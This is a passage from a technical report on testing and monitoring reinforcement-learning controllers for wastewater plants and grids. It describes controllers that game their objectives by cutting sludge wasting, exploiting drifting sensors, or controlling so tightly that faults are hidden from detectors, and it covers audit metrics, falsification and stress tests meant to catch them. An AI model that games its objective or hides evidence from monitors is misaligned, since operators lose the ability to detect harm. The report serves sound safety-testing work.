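Sparse sensing matters most for disinfectant, because water quality can vary between the few points where a utility measures it. Better sensing alone is not enough. The Lisbon station measured its tank level continuously, but alarms still increased when the objective weighted energy more heavily.

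An objective can omit harm to outsiders for longer because the organisation that tunes the controller does not bear that harm. A water utility, for example, pays its own electricity bill but is not harmed by the sewage it diverts to the river. Switching in power grids is an exception, since the grid operator pays for worn switches, yet most of the rewards in the survey leave switching out. Engineers still disagree about how much switching the equipment can tolerate.

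## Finding hidden failures in simulation before a controller is used

A hidden failure mode is a harmful pattern of operation that the usual scores do not reveal. Engineers can look for these patterns in simulation before a learned controller takes over real equipment. The tests range from comparing recordings of simulated runs, which takes the least computation, to running thousands of new simulations to search for conditions that make the controller fail, which takes the most.

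Most of these tests rely on audit metrics, quantities that engineers record to check a controller but leave out of its objective. If an audit metric were added to the objective, the controller could learn to improve the metric without reducing the harm, and the metric would no longer be an independent check.

### Comparing audit metrics with the reference policy

The engineer runs the learned policy and the reference policy through the same simulated weather, inflow and sensor noise, and stores every measurement and action. A script then calculates the audit metrics for both. For a treatment plant, useful metrics include:

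- the mass of solids in the plant at the end of the run, compared with the start;
- the longest unbroken period that each pollutant spends above its limit;
- the largest single change in each control handle, and the number of blower starts;
- chemical use per cubic metre of sewage;
- an index of the risk that sludge will stop settling.

Any metric that is clearly worse under the learned policy counts as a finding, however good the policy's score. A policy that stopped removing excess sludge would stand out on the first metric within days.

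The IWA Task Group provides a settling risk index because the benchmark's settler cannot simulate bulking. The index applies rules from operating experience to values that the simulation already calculates, such as oxygen and sludge age. Under one rule, the risk of bulking is high when oxygen is very low and the bacteria are removing a lot of organic matter. The index ranges from 0 to 1, and the Task Group treats 0.8 or more as severe. The low-oxygen policy in the earlier example would raise this index even though the simulated sludge kept settling normally.

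The index is meaningful only for comparisons. With fixed settings, BSM1 is at severe risk of some settling problem for 65% of the dry week, and BSM2 for 74% of the year. A single statistic is not enough to compare them. The average risk of bulking from low oxygen is slightly higher in BSM2 (0.36) than in BSM1 (0.32), but the risk is severe for 8% of the time in BSM1 and never in BSM2. The Task Group says the index still needs to be checked against data from full-scale plants.

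A long list of metrics also produces false alarms. If each of 20 independent metrics has a 5% chance of looking worse by chance alone, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. The engineer should repeat the comparison with new weather for any metric that looks suspicious. The test misses harms that the simulator does not calculate and faults that both policies share.

### Changing the weights and removing terms

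To test the reward and the training procedure, the engineer retrains the controller at a series of values for one reward weight, with several random seeds for each value, and plots the audit metrics against the weight. Gradual change is normal, but a jump between neighbouring values means that the controller has switched to a different strategy. The engineer can then check how close the intended weight is to the value where the switch occurs.

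Example:

A controller that minimises the OCI plus λ times the EQI, limited to the three oxygen set points in the study by Corominas and colleagues, would select a set point of 2 at λ = 0.75 and 1 at λ = 0.65. This 13% reduction in λ raises the EQI by 22%, from 6,181 to 7,517.

With only three settings, some jump is unavoidable, so the engineer should repeat the sweep with more closely spaced settings before concluding that the plant itself has a threshold.

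Simulations need to test a wide range of weights. The study of chemical dosing in northern China varied its weights by 20%. The predictive controller with a pollution price of about 3.3 cost units would favour spilling solids only after that price fell by 77%, so a 20% change could not reveal the problem. Multiplying and dividing each weight by ten is a safer starting point.

Setting a term's weight to zero shows how much the term affects the controller's behaviour. If behaviour barely changes, the designer should not count on the term for protection. If ammonia now exceeds its limit, the term was the main protection, and the designer should next test what happens when the sensor it relies on drifts.

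A sweep with a small network can miss a sudden change in behavior that appears only with a larger network, like the stopped car in the experiments by Pan and colleagues. It can also miss a threshold that the controller crosses only when two weights change together. Testing every pair of values takes many training runs. Nine values for each of two weights, with five seeds per pair, already require 405 runs.

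### Running the policy in a second simulator

The engineer stops all training and runs the finished policy in a different simulator of the plant. The reference policy has to run in both simulators too, because otherwise the engineer can't tell a fault in the finished policy from an ordinary difference between the simulators.

Example (invented figures for average ammonia, in grams of nitrogen per cubic metre):

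| | Reference policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Second simulator | 2.6 | 3.4 |

Ammonia rises by 0.6 under the reference policy because the models differ. It rises by 1.6 under the learned policy, so about 1.0 of that increase is specific to the learned policy, which probably relied on something true only in the training simulator.

Running the same equations in different software is a good way to catch coding errors, but it can't reveal failures that the equations omit, because every program uses the same biological model. The IWA Task Group compared several programs that implement the benchmarks and obtained very similar results. It expects the choice of program to matter only when two strategies perform almost equally well.

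The second model should differ in the part of the plant that the policy might exploit. The gas-extended BSM2 is a good choice for a policy that reduces aeration, because it calculates nitrous oxide. If the policy lets sludge build up, the settler is the more important part to change. The benchmark's settler contains no biological reactions, but the Task Group notes that denitrification in a real settler can be significant when the sludge layer is deep. The nitrogen gas this produces can lift sludge to the surface.

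A model fitted to plant data can also serve as the second simulator. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes one for the Avedøre plant in Denmark that predicts ammonia, nitrate, oxygen, nitrous oxide and suspended solids. Its typical error for ammonia is 0.8 grams of nitrogen per cubic metre over a long forecast, while ammonia at the plant ranges from 0.1 to 12. The paper recommends the model for comparing plans 12 to 36 hours ahead. The model could expose a policy that causes ammonia peaks, but 36 hours is too short to reveal sludge problems that take weeks to develop.

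If no second model exists, the engineer can alter the parameters of the first. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) describes an automated search for the smallest changes to a system that make an RL controller break a requirement. In a treatment plant, such a search could vary the growth rate of the nitrifying bacteria. If a 5% reduction causes a failure, the policy is fragile, because nobody knows the growth rate that precisely.

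Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence if they share assumptions. The gas-extended BSM2 was developed from the standard BSM2, so both could be wrong in the same way.

### Adding control handles one at a time

In the Croll experiments, the agent broke the effluent limits once it could control sludge wasting. An engineer can look for this kind of change deliberately:

1. Train the controller with one handle and leave the others to the reference policy.
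2. Record the score and the audit metrics.
3. Add one handle, train again from the beginning and compare.
4. Once all the handles are in use, widen their permitted ranges in the same way.

A step counts as a finding if the score improves while an audit metric gets worse. The policy must be retrained when the range is widened, because a policy trained with a narrow range has not learned how to use a wider one to raise its score.

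Each run must also last long enough for the new control handle to take effect. BSM1's one-week test is too short to test control of sludge wasting, which is partly why the IWA Task Group developed a long-term version, BSM1_LT.

The order of the steps can hide a failure that needs two handles at once. Seven handles form 21 pairs and 128 possible combinations, so few teams could retrain on all of them. Starting with the full set and removing one handle at a time requires fewer training runs. If removing a handle makes a failure disappear, the failure depends on that handle and possibly on others.

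### Searching for inputs that cause failure

The tests so far use the simulator's normal weather and inflow. Falsification instead searches for conditions under which a finished policy breaks a stated requirement. The engineer needs to express the requirement as a number so that the search can distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass.

#### Turning a requirement into a score

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for requirements about measurements that change over time. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) sets out STL's standard scoring rules. A requirement such as "ammonia is at most 4" has a margin of 4 minus the measurement. If the requirement must always hold during a period, its score is the lowest margin in that period. If it must hold only at some point, its score is the highest. The final score, called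 the robustness (ρ), is positive if the system meets the requirement and negative if it does not.

Consider the requirement that ammonia is never above 4 grams per cubic metre for longer than two hours. This means that every two-hour window must contain at least one moment when ammonia is at or below 4:

$$\rho = \min_{t}\ \max_{t' \in [t,\ t+2\,\mathrm{h}]} \bigl(4 - \mathrm{NH}(t')\bigr)$$

Example:

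An analyser gives these invented readings every half hour:

| Hours | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

There are five complete two-hour windows:

| Window (hours) | Lowest ammonia | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 to 3 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 to 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
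| 2 to 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The lowest margin, ρ, is 0.3, so the plant meets the requirement. If the reading at two hours were 4.2 instead of 3.7, ammonia would stay above 4 from 0.5 to 3.5 hours, ρ would be −0.2, and the plant would fail the requirement.

The example also shows a weakness in the requirement. A single dip is enough to pass, even though six of the seven readings between 0.5 and 3.5 hours are above 4. A peak of 50 instead of 5.8 would have given the same result. A designer could add a second requirement that ammonia never exceeds 8, and use the lower of the two robustness values.

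The size of the margin also matters. Passing by a robustness margin of 0.3 would not be convincing in a simulator like the Avedøre model, whose typical error is 0.8.

#### How the search works

*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which treats the plant and controller as a black box:

1. Choose a random input, such as a pattern of sewage flow for the week.
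2. Simulate the plant and calculate ρ.
3. Change the input slightly and simulate again.
4. Continue from the better input most of the time, but occasionally from the worse one, to avoid getting stuck.
5. Stop when ρ is negative or when the budget runs out.

Engineers keep the search manageable by describing each input with a few numbers. In an example from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds, and each input consists of seven numbers for the throttle over time and three for the brake. One input produces a top speed of 119.6, for a robustness (the margin below the limit) of about 0.4. Another reaches 120.2, for a robustness of −0.2, and is a counterexample. A pass-or-fail result would be the same for the first input as for a car that never moved, so it could not guide the search toward a violation.

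In their own method, a large language model proposes the inputs. It receives the signal names, earlier results, and the time when the margin was smallest. The method needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools for 14 of 21 benchmark requirements. For six requirements, its first attempt usually succeeded, because a language model can use the meaning of a name such as "throttle", while a numerical optimiser can't. The names of flows and tanks in a treatment plant could help in the same way. But the benchmarks are public, and the model may have seen similar problems in its training data, so the advantage could be smaller for an unfamiliar plant.

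Searching for failures takes a long time when the simulator is slow. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) searches a fast learned approximation instead, then checks each candidate failure on the original system. It uses false candidates to improve the approximation.

Even the original simulator can produce false findings, because falsification pushes it towards extreme conditions. The IWA Task Group tested its benchmark programs under normal operation but not extreme conditions, where it cannot rule out further numerical errors. An engineer should check that any failure also occurs in a second program before changing the controller.

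#### Storms at a Scottish treatment plant

Laino, Wooding and colleagues (2024), in *A logic-based resilience metric for water resource recovery facilities*, applied STL to a large plant in Scotland that serves a population equivalent of 574,000. They translated the British discharge rules for BOD and COD into robustness formulas. For BOD, with *x* in the incoming sewage and *y* in the effluent, the formula is

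$$\rho_{\mathrm{BOD}} = \min\bigl(50-y,\ \max(25-y,\ 0.3x-y)\bigr)$$

The effluent's BOD must always stay below 50 milligrams per litre. It must also be below 25 unless the plant removes at least 70% of the BOD.

Example:

With 200 milligrams per litre coming in and 30 going out, the plant has removed 85%, and ρ is 20. If rain dilutes the incoming sewage to 60 while the effluent stays at 30, the plant has removed only 50%, ρ is −5, and the same effluent now breaks the rules.

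The researchers calibrated a simulator on plant data from November and December 2021. They then ran 1,000 simulations of 60 days, each with a five-day storm. The storm's intensity was constant within each simulation and chosen at random between 0 and 10 millimetres an hour. Breaches began at about 1.86 millimetres an hour.

Laino and colleagues conclude that the plant has limited resilience because this value, 1.86 millimetres of rain an hour, is near the bottom of the range they tested. But the range was extreme. Five days of rain at that rate would bring about 45 millimetres a day, while the wettest day in the calibration period had about 25. A storm at the top of the range would bring 1,200 millimetres in total.

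A guided search would have needed far fewer runs than random sampling. If robustness falls steadily as rain increases, an engineer can halve the range of rainfall after each simulation and locate the threshold to within 0.01 millimetres an hour in ten runs. Random sampling is more useful when several conditions vary at once. The study tested the plant's existing configuration rather than a learned controller, and it left nitrogen and phosphorus for later work. A policy that raised ammonia would therefore pass the study's requirements.

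#### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a second RL agent, the adversary, controls the disturbances. At each step it chooses an event, such as a sensor fault or a surge of sewage, and it learns which sequences make the controller fail. A common form of its reward is

$$R = \sum_t \ln p(x_t) - C \cdot \mathbf{1}(\text{no failure})$$

where *p* is the probability of each event *x*, and *C* is a penalty for ending the run without a failure. The logarithms steer the adversary towards likely failures and away from absurd ones.

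Example:

A controller fails if a toxic discharge and an ammonia sensor fault coincide, each with a probability of 1%. It also fails if three pumps break independently, each with a probability of 0.1%. The log probabilities add up to −9.2 for the first combination and −20.7 for the second, so the first gives the adversary a higher score. If *C* were only 15, an uneventful week would score higher than the three broken pumps, and an adversary maximizing its score would not report that failure.

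The closest application to infrastructure is in power grids. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) uses RL both to run a simulated grid and to find the attacks that do the most damage to the controller. It reports that RL agents struggle to adapt when power lines disconnect, in situations that would cause a blackout on a real grid.

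Checking every combination of outages soon becomes impractical. RL2Grid's largest grids have 186 lines, which gives 17,205 possible pairs of outages and about 1.06 million sets of three. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested its agent with multiple outages and found that it kept the grid stable more effectively than having no agent. But the outages and loads were so severe that the grid without an agent often failed in a single step. A collapse that comes before any controller could respond provides no evidence about the policy, so engineers should count such cases separately.

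Adaptive stress testing depends on the probabilities in the simulator. BSM1_LT models harmful industrial discharges as random switches between three states: none, inhibitory and toxic. The IWA Task Group ruled out direct switches from inhibitory to toxic to avoid a complete collapse of the simulated bacteria. That switch has zero probability, so an adversary that follows the model will never try it.

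### Estimating how often rare failures occur

An adversary can find a likely route to failure, but it does not estimate how often the controller will fail. The direct way to estimate this is to simulate many random weeks and count the failures.

If a failure has probability *p* in each independent week, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* weeks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 weeks, a 95% chance requires

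$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0001)} \approx 30{,}000$$

This is about 576 simulated years. If each simulated week takes one minute to compute, the runs would take three weeks on one processor. A single plant would have such a failure about once in 192 years, but 1,000 plants running the same policy would have about five a year between them.

Shorter tests cannot rule out a fairly high failure rate. After 1,000 weeks without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000 weeks, or one failure every six years. Estimating the rate takes a larger sample than observing a single failure. If the true rate is one failure in 10,000 weeks, a sample of 30,000 weeks would contain three on average, and the standard error would be 58% of the true rate.

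Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. The engineer makes dangerous events more common in the simulator and then gives each failure a lower weight to compensate:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(\text{failure in run } i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here, *p*(*x*) is the normal probability of the events in a run, and *q*(*x*) is their probability in the altered simulator.

Example:

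In the earlier example, the controller fails when a toxic discharge and a sensor fault occur in the same week. Each has a probability of 1%, so this failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The engineer raises both probabilities to 50%, so a quarter of the runs fail, and weights each failure by (0.01/0.5)², or 0.0004. If 250 of 1,000 runs fail, the estimate is 250 × 0.0004/1,000, which is again 1 in 10,000.

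Eleven runs now give a better than 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 5.5% of the estimate. Reaching the same precision with ordinary weeks would take more than 3 million of them.

The reduction in runs depends on knowing which events to make more common. If the engineer doesn't make pump failures more common, the three broken pumps will remain as rare as before, and 1,000 runs would almost certainly miss them. Using adaptive stress testing first can help, because the failures it finds suggest which probabilities to raise. If the engineer makes a relevant event less common by mistake, the few failures that involve it will have very large weights, and the estimate will vary widely from one sample to the next.

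### Failures outside the requirement or the simulator

A search can find a failure only if it breaches a written requirement and the simulator can produce it. Suppose an engineer tests the low-oxygen policy in BSM1 against the ammonia requirement. The search may find a rainy week in which ammonia stays too high, but it cannot find sludge bulking because BSM1 cannot simulate it. Adding a requirement on effluent solids would not reveal bulking unless the engineer also replaced the settler model.

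Running more simulations does not reduce the uncertainty about whether the simulator represents every way the real plant can fail. If there is a 5% chance that it misses one, that chance is still 5% after 30,000 simulated weeks without a failure. Once a policy has passed a reasonable search for failures, testing it against another requirement or on a different model of the plant is likely to reveal more than simulating another thousand storms.

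## Detecting failures in a running system

A learned controller's score is poor evidence that it is running a real plant well. The Croll agent that stopped wasting sludge cut the measured cost by 11.5%, so a display of that cost would have shown steady improvement while the effluent exceeded its limits. Operators therefore need evidence from outside the policy's objective. They can compare the policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, or check whether the plant's measurements are physically consistent.

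A running plant has one disadvantage compared with a simulator. Nobody can replay last week's weather and sewage with the reference policy in charge.

### Comparing actions

Operators can still calculate what the reference policy would have done. They give both policies the same measurements, carry out only the learned policy's action, and record how far the two differ. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action *a*, one measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, here in its squared form:

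$$H = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a\left(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

It is 0 if the policies behave identically and 1 if they have no action in common.

Example:

In one state, the reference policy raises the air supply with probability 10%, holds it with probability 80% and lowers it with probability 10%. The learned policy raises it with probability 5%, holds it with probability 15% and lowers it with probability 80%. The distance between these two distributions is 0.30.

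Pan and colleagues used such distances in an anomaly-detection task called Polynomaly. They trained policies with networks of different sizes on their traffic and COVID simulations, and one author labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward. Removing ambiguous cases left 74 policies, of which 38 were problematic. The detector is given a trusted policy with acceptable but not maximal reward and has to pick out the problematic policies without access to the true reward.

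The detectors measure the distance at regular steps and take either its mean or its range over the whole run. The mean responds to steady departures, while the range responds to occasional large ones and is zero if a policy departs by the same amount at every step.

The table gives the chance that a detector scores a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%. (The Jensen-Shannon divergence is another measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.)

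| Task and fault in the proxy | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging: wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging: speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging: speed in place of commuting time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck: wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
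| COVID: no political cost | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The third row covers the proxy that led large networks to stop the car on the ramp, and both detectors based on means did little better than guessing there. The trusted policy in that task was a network with only four hidden units, so acceptable policies may have differed from it almost as much as problematic ones did.

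The better results are based on few cases. The bottleneck task has only three acceptable policies, so its 88.9% comes from 27 pairs. Pan and colleagues also report an F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies found. For merging with wrong weights, all three detectors reach 0.824 at their best threshold, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

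### Comparing the states a policy reaches

Small differences in action can add up to a large difference in the condition of the plant. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,p_t(s,a)$$

*p*ₜ(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the plant is in state *s* at step *t* and the policy takes action *a*. With a discount factor γ close to 1, μ is roughly the share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair.

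Example:

A reference policy keeps between 24 and 26 tonnes of solids in the plant and varies the waste flow from hour to hour by up to 20% around its average. A learned policy varies the flow by the same percentage around a 10% lower average. The two ranges of flow largely overlap, so a comparison of actions shows only a modest difference. But if sludge production and losses over the weir stay the same, the solids in the plant must rise by about 11% before the smaller flow removes as much as the reference flow did. The plant then holds 26.7 to 28.9 tonnes, which is more than it ever holds under the reference policy.

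A proxy's correlation with the true reward, measured under a reference policy, is no guide to what happens in states that policy never reaches. An alarm triggered by such states means that evidence no longer supports the proxy score, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

The evidence for comparing occupancies comes from training. Laidlaw and colleagues penalised policies for departing from the reference policy, measuring the departure by either actions or occupancy. Penalties on occupancy led to higher true reward in all their environments, whereas penalties on actions were hard to tune in some. This suggests that occupancy captures more of the harmful departures, but an alarm, unlike a training penalty, also needs a threshold that separates harmful policies from harmless ones.

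Measuring occupancy on a real plant is harder than comparing actions because the reference policy's states have to come from old records or a simulator, and an unusually wet month can look like a change of policy. Running the reference policy in a simulator with the month's actual inflow can help, but errors in the simulator then add to the measured difference.

### Why good policies also raise alarms

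Distance from the reference policy doesn't show whether a change is harmful. A policy has to act differently from the old controller whether it saves energy harmlessly or causes damage. The TD3 agent with seven handles would probably have triggered an alarm even though it met the effluent limits.

Example:

A utility checks 100 policy updates, of which five are harmful. Its detector catches 80% of harmful updates and wrongly flags 20% of the others. It therefore raises four correct alarms and 19 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is for a harmful update.

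About half the policies in Polynomaly were problematic, so alarms look more reliable there than they would at a utility where such policies are rarer. An alarm is best treated as a reason to examine the states and actions that contributed most to the distance between the learned policy and the trusted one. If the learned policy differs mainly by wasting less sludge, for example, engineers know which physical check to make next.

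A lack of alarms is also weak evidence that the system is doing no harm. If the old controller already produced a lot of nitrous oxide, a learned policy that copies it will stay close to the reference and trigger no alarm.

Pan and colleagues suggest that designers could add a detector to the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour. They warn that the detector would then have to stay reliable while the policy is optimised against it. The utility would also need a different detector for monitoring, just as it would need a different audit metric if it added one to the objective.

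### Solids and nitrogen balances

Solids that enter a plant or grow in it must leave or stay there. Over any period,

$$\text{change in stored solids} = \text{production} - \text{solids wasted} - \text{solids in the effluent}$$

Operators can estimate production from the incoming organic load and the plant's records. They can then calculate how much the stored mass should have changed and compare the result with readings from probes in the tanks.

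Example:

In the steady-state BSM1 example, the plant produces 2,688 kilograms of solids a day. It removes 2,462 through the waste valve and loses 226 over the weir. Suppose a controller closes that valve.

| Solids (kg/day) | Valve open | Valve closed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected production | 2,688 | 2,688 |
| Wasted | 2,462 | 0 |
| In the effluent | 226 | 226 |
| Left in the plant | 0 | 2,462 |

If all of it stays in the reactors, the concentration there rises by about 410 grams per cubic metre after one day and 2,870 after a week. With the probe noise of 250 assumed in BSM1, a reading after one day would suggest a problem, and readings over a few days would leave little doubt.

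If the probes show no such rise, the missing solids may be in the settler, where a sludge-level meter would detect them, or they may have left over the weir undetected because the effluent probe was fouled. The balance shows how much is missing but not where it went.

Small changes are harder to find this way. A 10% cut in wasting at first leaves an extra 246 kilograms a day in the plant, which is less than a 10% error in the production estimate. The stored mass is the better signal in that case, because the difference builds up to nearly 3 tonnes.

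A nitrogen balance works the same way, with nitrogen leaving in the effluent, the sludge and as gas. It can reveal a faulty nitrate analyser but not a modest rise in nitrous oxide. The BSM2G plant receives 1,140 kilograms of nitrogen a day, so a 2% error in that figure is 23 kilograms. That is 12 times the extra nitrous oxide nitrogen that, in the earlier calculation, would cancel the climate benefit of the lower oxygen set point.

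### Independent sensors and gas measurements

A controller can improve its score by exploiting a faulty sensor. If an ammonium analyser reads too low, a controller that minimises energy can reduce aeration without any apparent loss of effluent quality. A second analyser that neither the policy nor the reward uses would show the disagreement, and a third would usually show which one is wrong. Instruments in the same tank can foul together, so operators still need occasional laboratory samples to check them all.

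Operators need separate instruments to detect nitrous oxide. They can measure it in the gas leaving the tanks, using either fixed covers or floating hoods that enclose about a square metre of surface. *Unravelling the spatial variation of nitrous oxide emissions* describes an online method that samples the gas at several points in turn along a full-scale reactor.

The alternative is to measure N2O with a probe in the water. *Time Series Dataset for Modeling and Forecasting of N2O in Wastewater Treatment* (2024) describes one that is accurate to within 5% if the water stays within 3 °C of the temperature at calibration. Operators should recalibrate it about every two months, and the manufacturer guarantees the sensor head for only four months. The dataset does not include calibration dates, so a slow trend in the readings could be sensor drift. The probe also measures only dissolved N2O, so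 operators have to calculate how much escapes into the air.

*Enhancing the interpretability of spatially variable N2O model predictions with soft sensors* (Raeisi Gahrouei, Ramin and colleagues, 2026) puts the analytical uncertainty of N2O measurements and calculations at 10 to 25%, so a controller that raised emissions by 10% could escape notice even with instruments in place.

### How sampling distorts nitrous oxide estimates

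The Kralingseveer plant in the Netherlands has covered tanks, which allowed researchers to measure its nitrous oxide every 25 minutes. Daelman, De Baets and colleagues analysed 416 days of these data in *Influence of sampling strategies on the estimated nitrous oxide emission from wastewater treatment plants* (2013). Emissions averaged 91 kilograms of nitrogen a day, but the plant emitted none for two weeks in November 2010 and reached its highest daily value, 455 kilograms, in March 2011.

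The researchers then applied the sampling plans of earlier studies to the same data. They calculated every result that a campaign of 24 hours or seven days could have produced if it started on a permitted weekday, and they simulated weekly and single samples taken during working hours. They conclude that short campaigns cannot accurately estimate a plant's average emissions, and that only continuous measurement captures the variation within a day. During one week in December, for example, emissions peaked at midnight and were lowest in the morning. Samples taken in office hours would have missed the peak. (Daelman and colleagues stress that this week does not represent the whole period.)

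These swings can hide or imitate the effect of a new controller. If the plant had measured for a week in November, installed a learned policy and measured again in March, the policy would have appeared to cause a very large increase. If it had measured first in March and then in November, a harmful policy could have appeared to eliminate emissions. The following autumn showed no clear trend, so comparing the same month in different years is also unreliable.

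Gruber (2019), in *N2O emission in full scale wastewater treatment*, recommends measurement campaigns that cover the full yearly range of sewage temperatures, with a reading at least every 30 minutes. In a soil study, *Sampling frequency affects estimates of annual nitrous oxide fluxes*, daily measurements kept the annual estimate within 10% of the expected value for every dataset, while measurements on three days a week did so for only a quarter of them. The frequency needed depended on how episodic the emissions were, not on their size. If the same holds in treatment plants, a control policy that concentrates emissions in short bursts would make an existing sampling plan less accurate.

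Location matters as much as timing. Raeisi Gahrouei and colleagues examined a reduced set of the Kralingseveer data, in which the plant emitted 94.5 kilograms a day:

| Location | Emissions (kg N/day) | Correlation with the plant's total |
|---|---|---|
| North carrousel | 38.9 | 0.96 |
| South carrousel | 30.9 | Not given separately |
| Plug-flow reactor | 24.7 | 0.20 |

Under the plant's existing control, an instrument in the north carrousel (a looped tank) would have tracked total emissions closely. A learned policy could change that relationship by moving emissions from the measured tank to another.

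Operators with two parallel tanks can compare policies without seasonal changes distorting the result by running the old policy in one tank and the new policy in the other at the same time. They first need to know how the tanks differ under identical control. At Kralingseveer, the north carrousel emitted about 26% more than the south one.

Some plants may prefer to estimate nitrous oxide with a soft sensor, a model that calculates it from ordinary measurements. In the same study, four of five machine-learning models predicted the measured emissions well, but the ranking of inputs by importance differed between models and between measuring locations. A soft sensor fitted under the old controller may therefore lose accuracy when operators need it, after a new controller changes how those inputs relate to each other.

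Fixed emission factors stay the same whatever the policy does, and they may also be far too low. According to *Estimation of countrywide N2O emissions from wastewater treatment in Switzerland*, factors in standard reporting guidelines ranged from 0.03% to 0.14% of the nitrogen load, well below long-term measurements. A 2019 revision widened the range to 0.01–2.9%.

### How good control can hide a fault

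Feedback can remove the symptoms that a monitor looks for.

Example:

An oxygen probe drifts until it reads 0.5 grams per cubic metre too high. A PI controller holds the reading at its set point of 2, so the true concentration falls to 1.5. The oxygen chart is still a flat line at 2. The fault appears only in the air supply, which is lower than the sewage load would normally require.

A learned policy can also hide a biological problem. If nitrifying bacteria are dying off, the policy can keep ammonium steady for a time by adding more air. Air use per kilogram of ammonium removed would rise first, so it is a better warning sign than the ammonium level.

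Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Detection—Control Games under Hidden Modes*, analyse this problem mathematically. Their system has a normal mode and a degraded mode, and neither the controller nor the detector can observe directly which one is active:

$$x_{k+1} = A_\theta x_k + B_\theta u_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = C_\theta x_k + v_k$$

The state *x* is the deviation from the target, *u* is the control action and *y* is the measurement. The matrices *A*, *B* and *C* depend on the mode θ, and *w* and *v* are random noise.

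The detector estimates the probability that the system is in its normal mode. It adjusts the logarithm of the odds, *z*, after each measurement:

$$z_k = z_{k-1} + \ell_k$$

The evidence ℓ is positive if the normal model predicted the measurement better and negative if the degraded one did. The controller combines the two models according to the detector's estimate and picks actions that keep deviations and control effort low.

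Nguyen and Zhu treat this as a game. The controller and the detector each optimize their own objective given what the other does, but the combination can still be bad for the system. The controller's objective doesn't reward it for leaving evidence the detector can use. Strong control shrinks the deviations, which also shrinks the difference between the two models' predictions.

Example (invented, with a single state variable):

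With no control action, the normal model predicts that the next measurement will equal the current deviation, and the degraded model predicts 1.2 times that. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. At a deviation of 1, the predictions differ by 0.2, and each measurement provides 2 units of evidence on average. Moving from 99% confidence in the normal mode to 99% confidence in the degraded mode takes 9.2 units, or about five measurements. If tighter control keeps the deviation at 0.1, each measurement provides only 0.02 units on average, and the same change takes about 460 measurements.

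The main theorem sets an upper limit on the evidence from a single measurement. The limit falls as the controller's safety margin, which measures how strongly it stabilises the system, increases. The proof assumes that:

- the detector knows the matrices for both modes;
- prediction errors have the same spread in both modes;
- errors in estimating the state stay within a known bound;
- the strength of the controller's response is bounded;
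- the trajectories are free of noise and the detector's estimate is held fixed while the limit is calculated.

The system must also stay in one mode long enough for evidence to build up.

In simulations with three state variables, the most aggressive controller generally performed best when the mode never changed. When the mode switched occasionally, several gentler controllers did better because the detector detected the change sooner when they were in use. Making the detector respond four to eight times as strongly to each measurement shortened the detection delay and partly restored the aggressive controller's advantage. In repeated runs with different noise, the reversal still appeared in the median for some settings, but not in every run.

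This result comes from a small linear system with two known modes, in which neither component learns. A treatment plant is nonlinear, and its hidden failure modes are by definition unknown. The mechanism is still plausible there, because any controller that removes deviations also removes information about their cause. One practical response is to change a set point slightly at planned times and check whether the plant reacts as it used to, although this makes control slightly worse during the test.

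### Testing monitors on BSM1_LT

Monitoring methods need a common test for the same reason controllers do, and BSM1_LT, the long-term version of BSM1, provides one. It scores 364 days of operation and includes seasonal temperatures, toxic discharges and models of faulty sensors and actuators, so the user knows exactly when each fault begins and ends.

At every sampling time, the IWA Task Group's fault-detection index compares the monitor's verdict with the true condition and assigns penalty points. A false alarm costs a fixed amount. The penalty for a missed fault grows with the time since the fault began:

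$$P(k) = P_0 + (P_{\text{sat}}-P_0)\left(1-e^{-k/\tau}\right)$$

Here, *k* is the time since the fault began, *P*₀ is the base penalty, *P*_sat is the maximum penalty and τ reflects how urgent detection is. A monitor that detects a fault and then loses it gets extra penalty points, because operators stop trusting alarms that switch on and off. The final score is 100% for a monitor with no penalties and 0% for one that is always wrong.

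Example:

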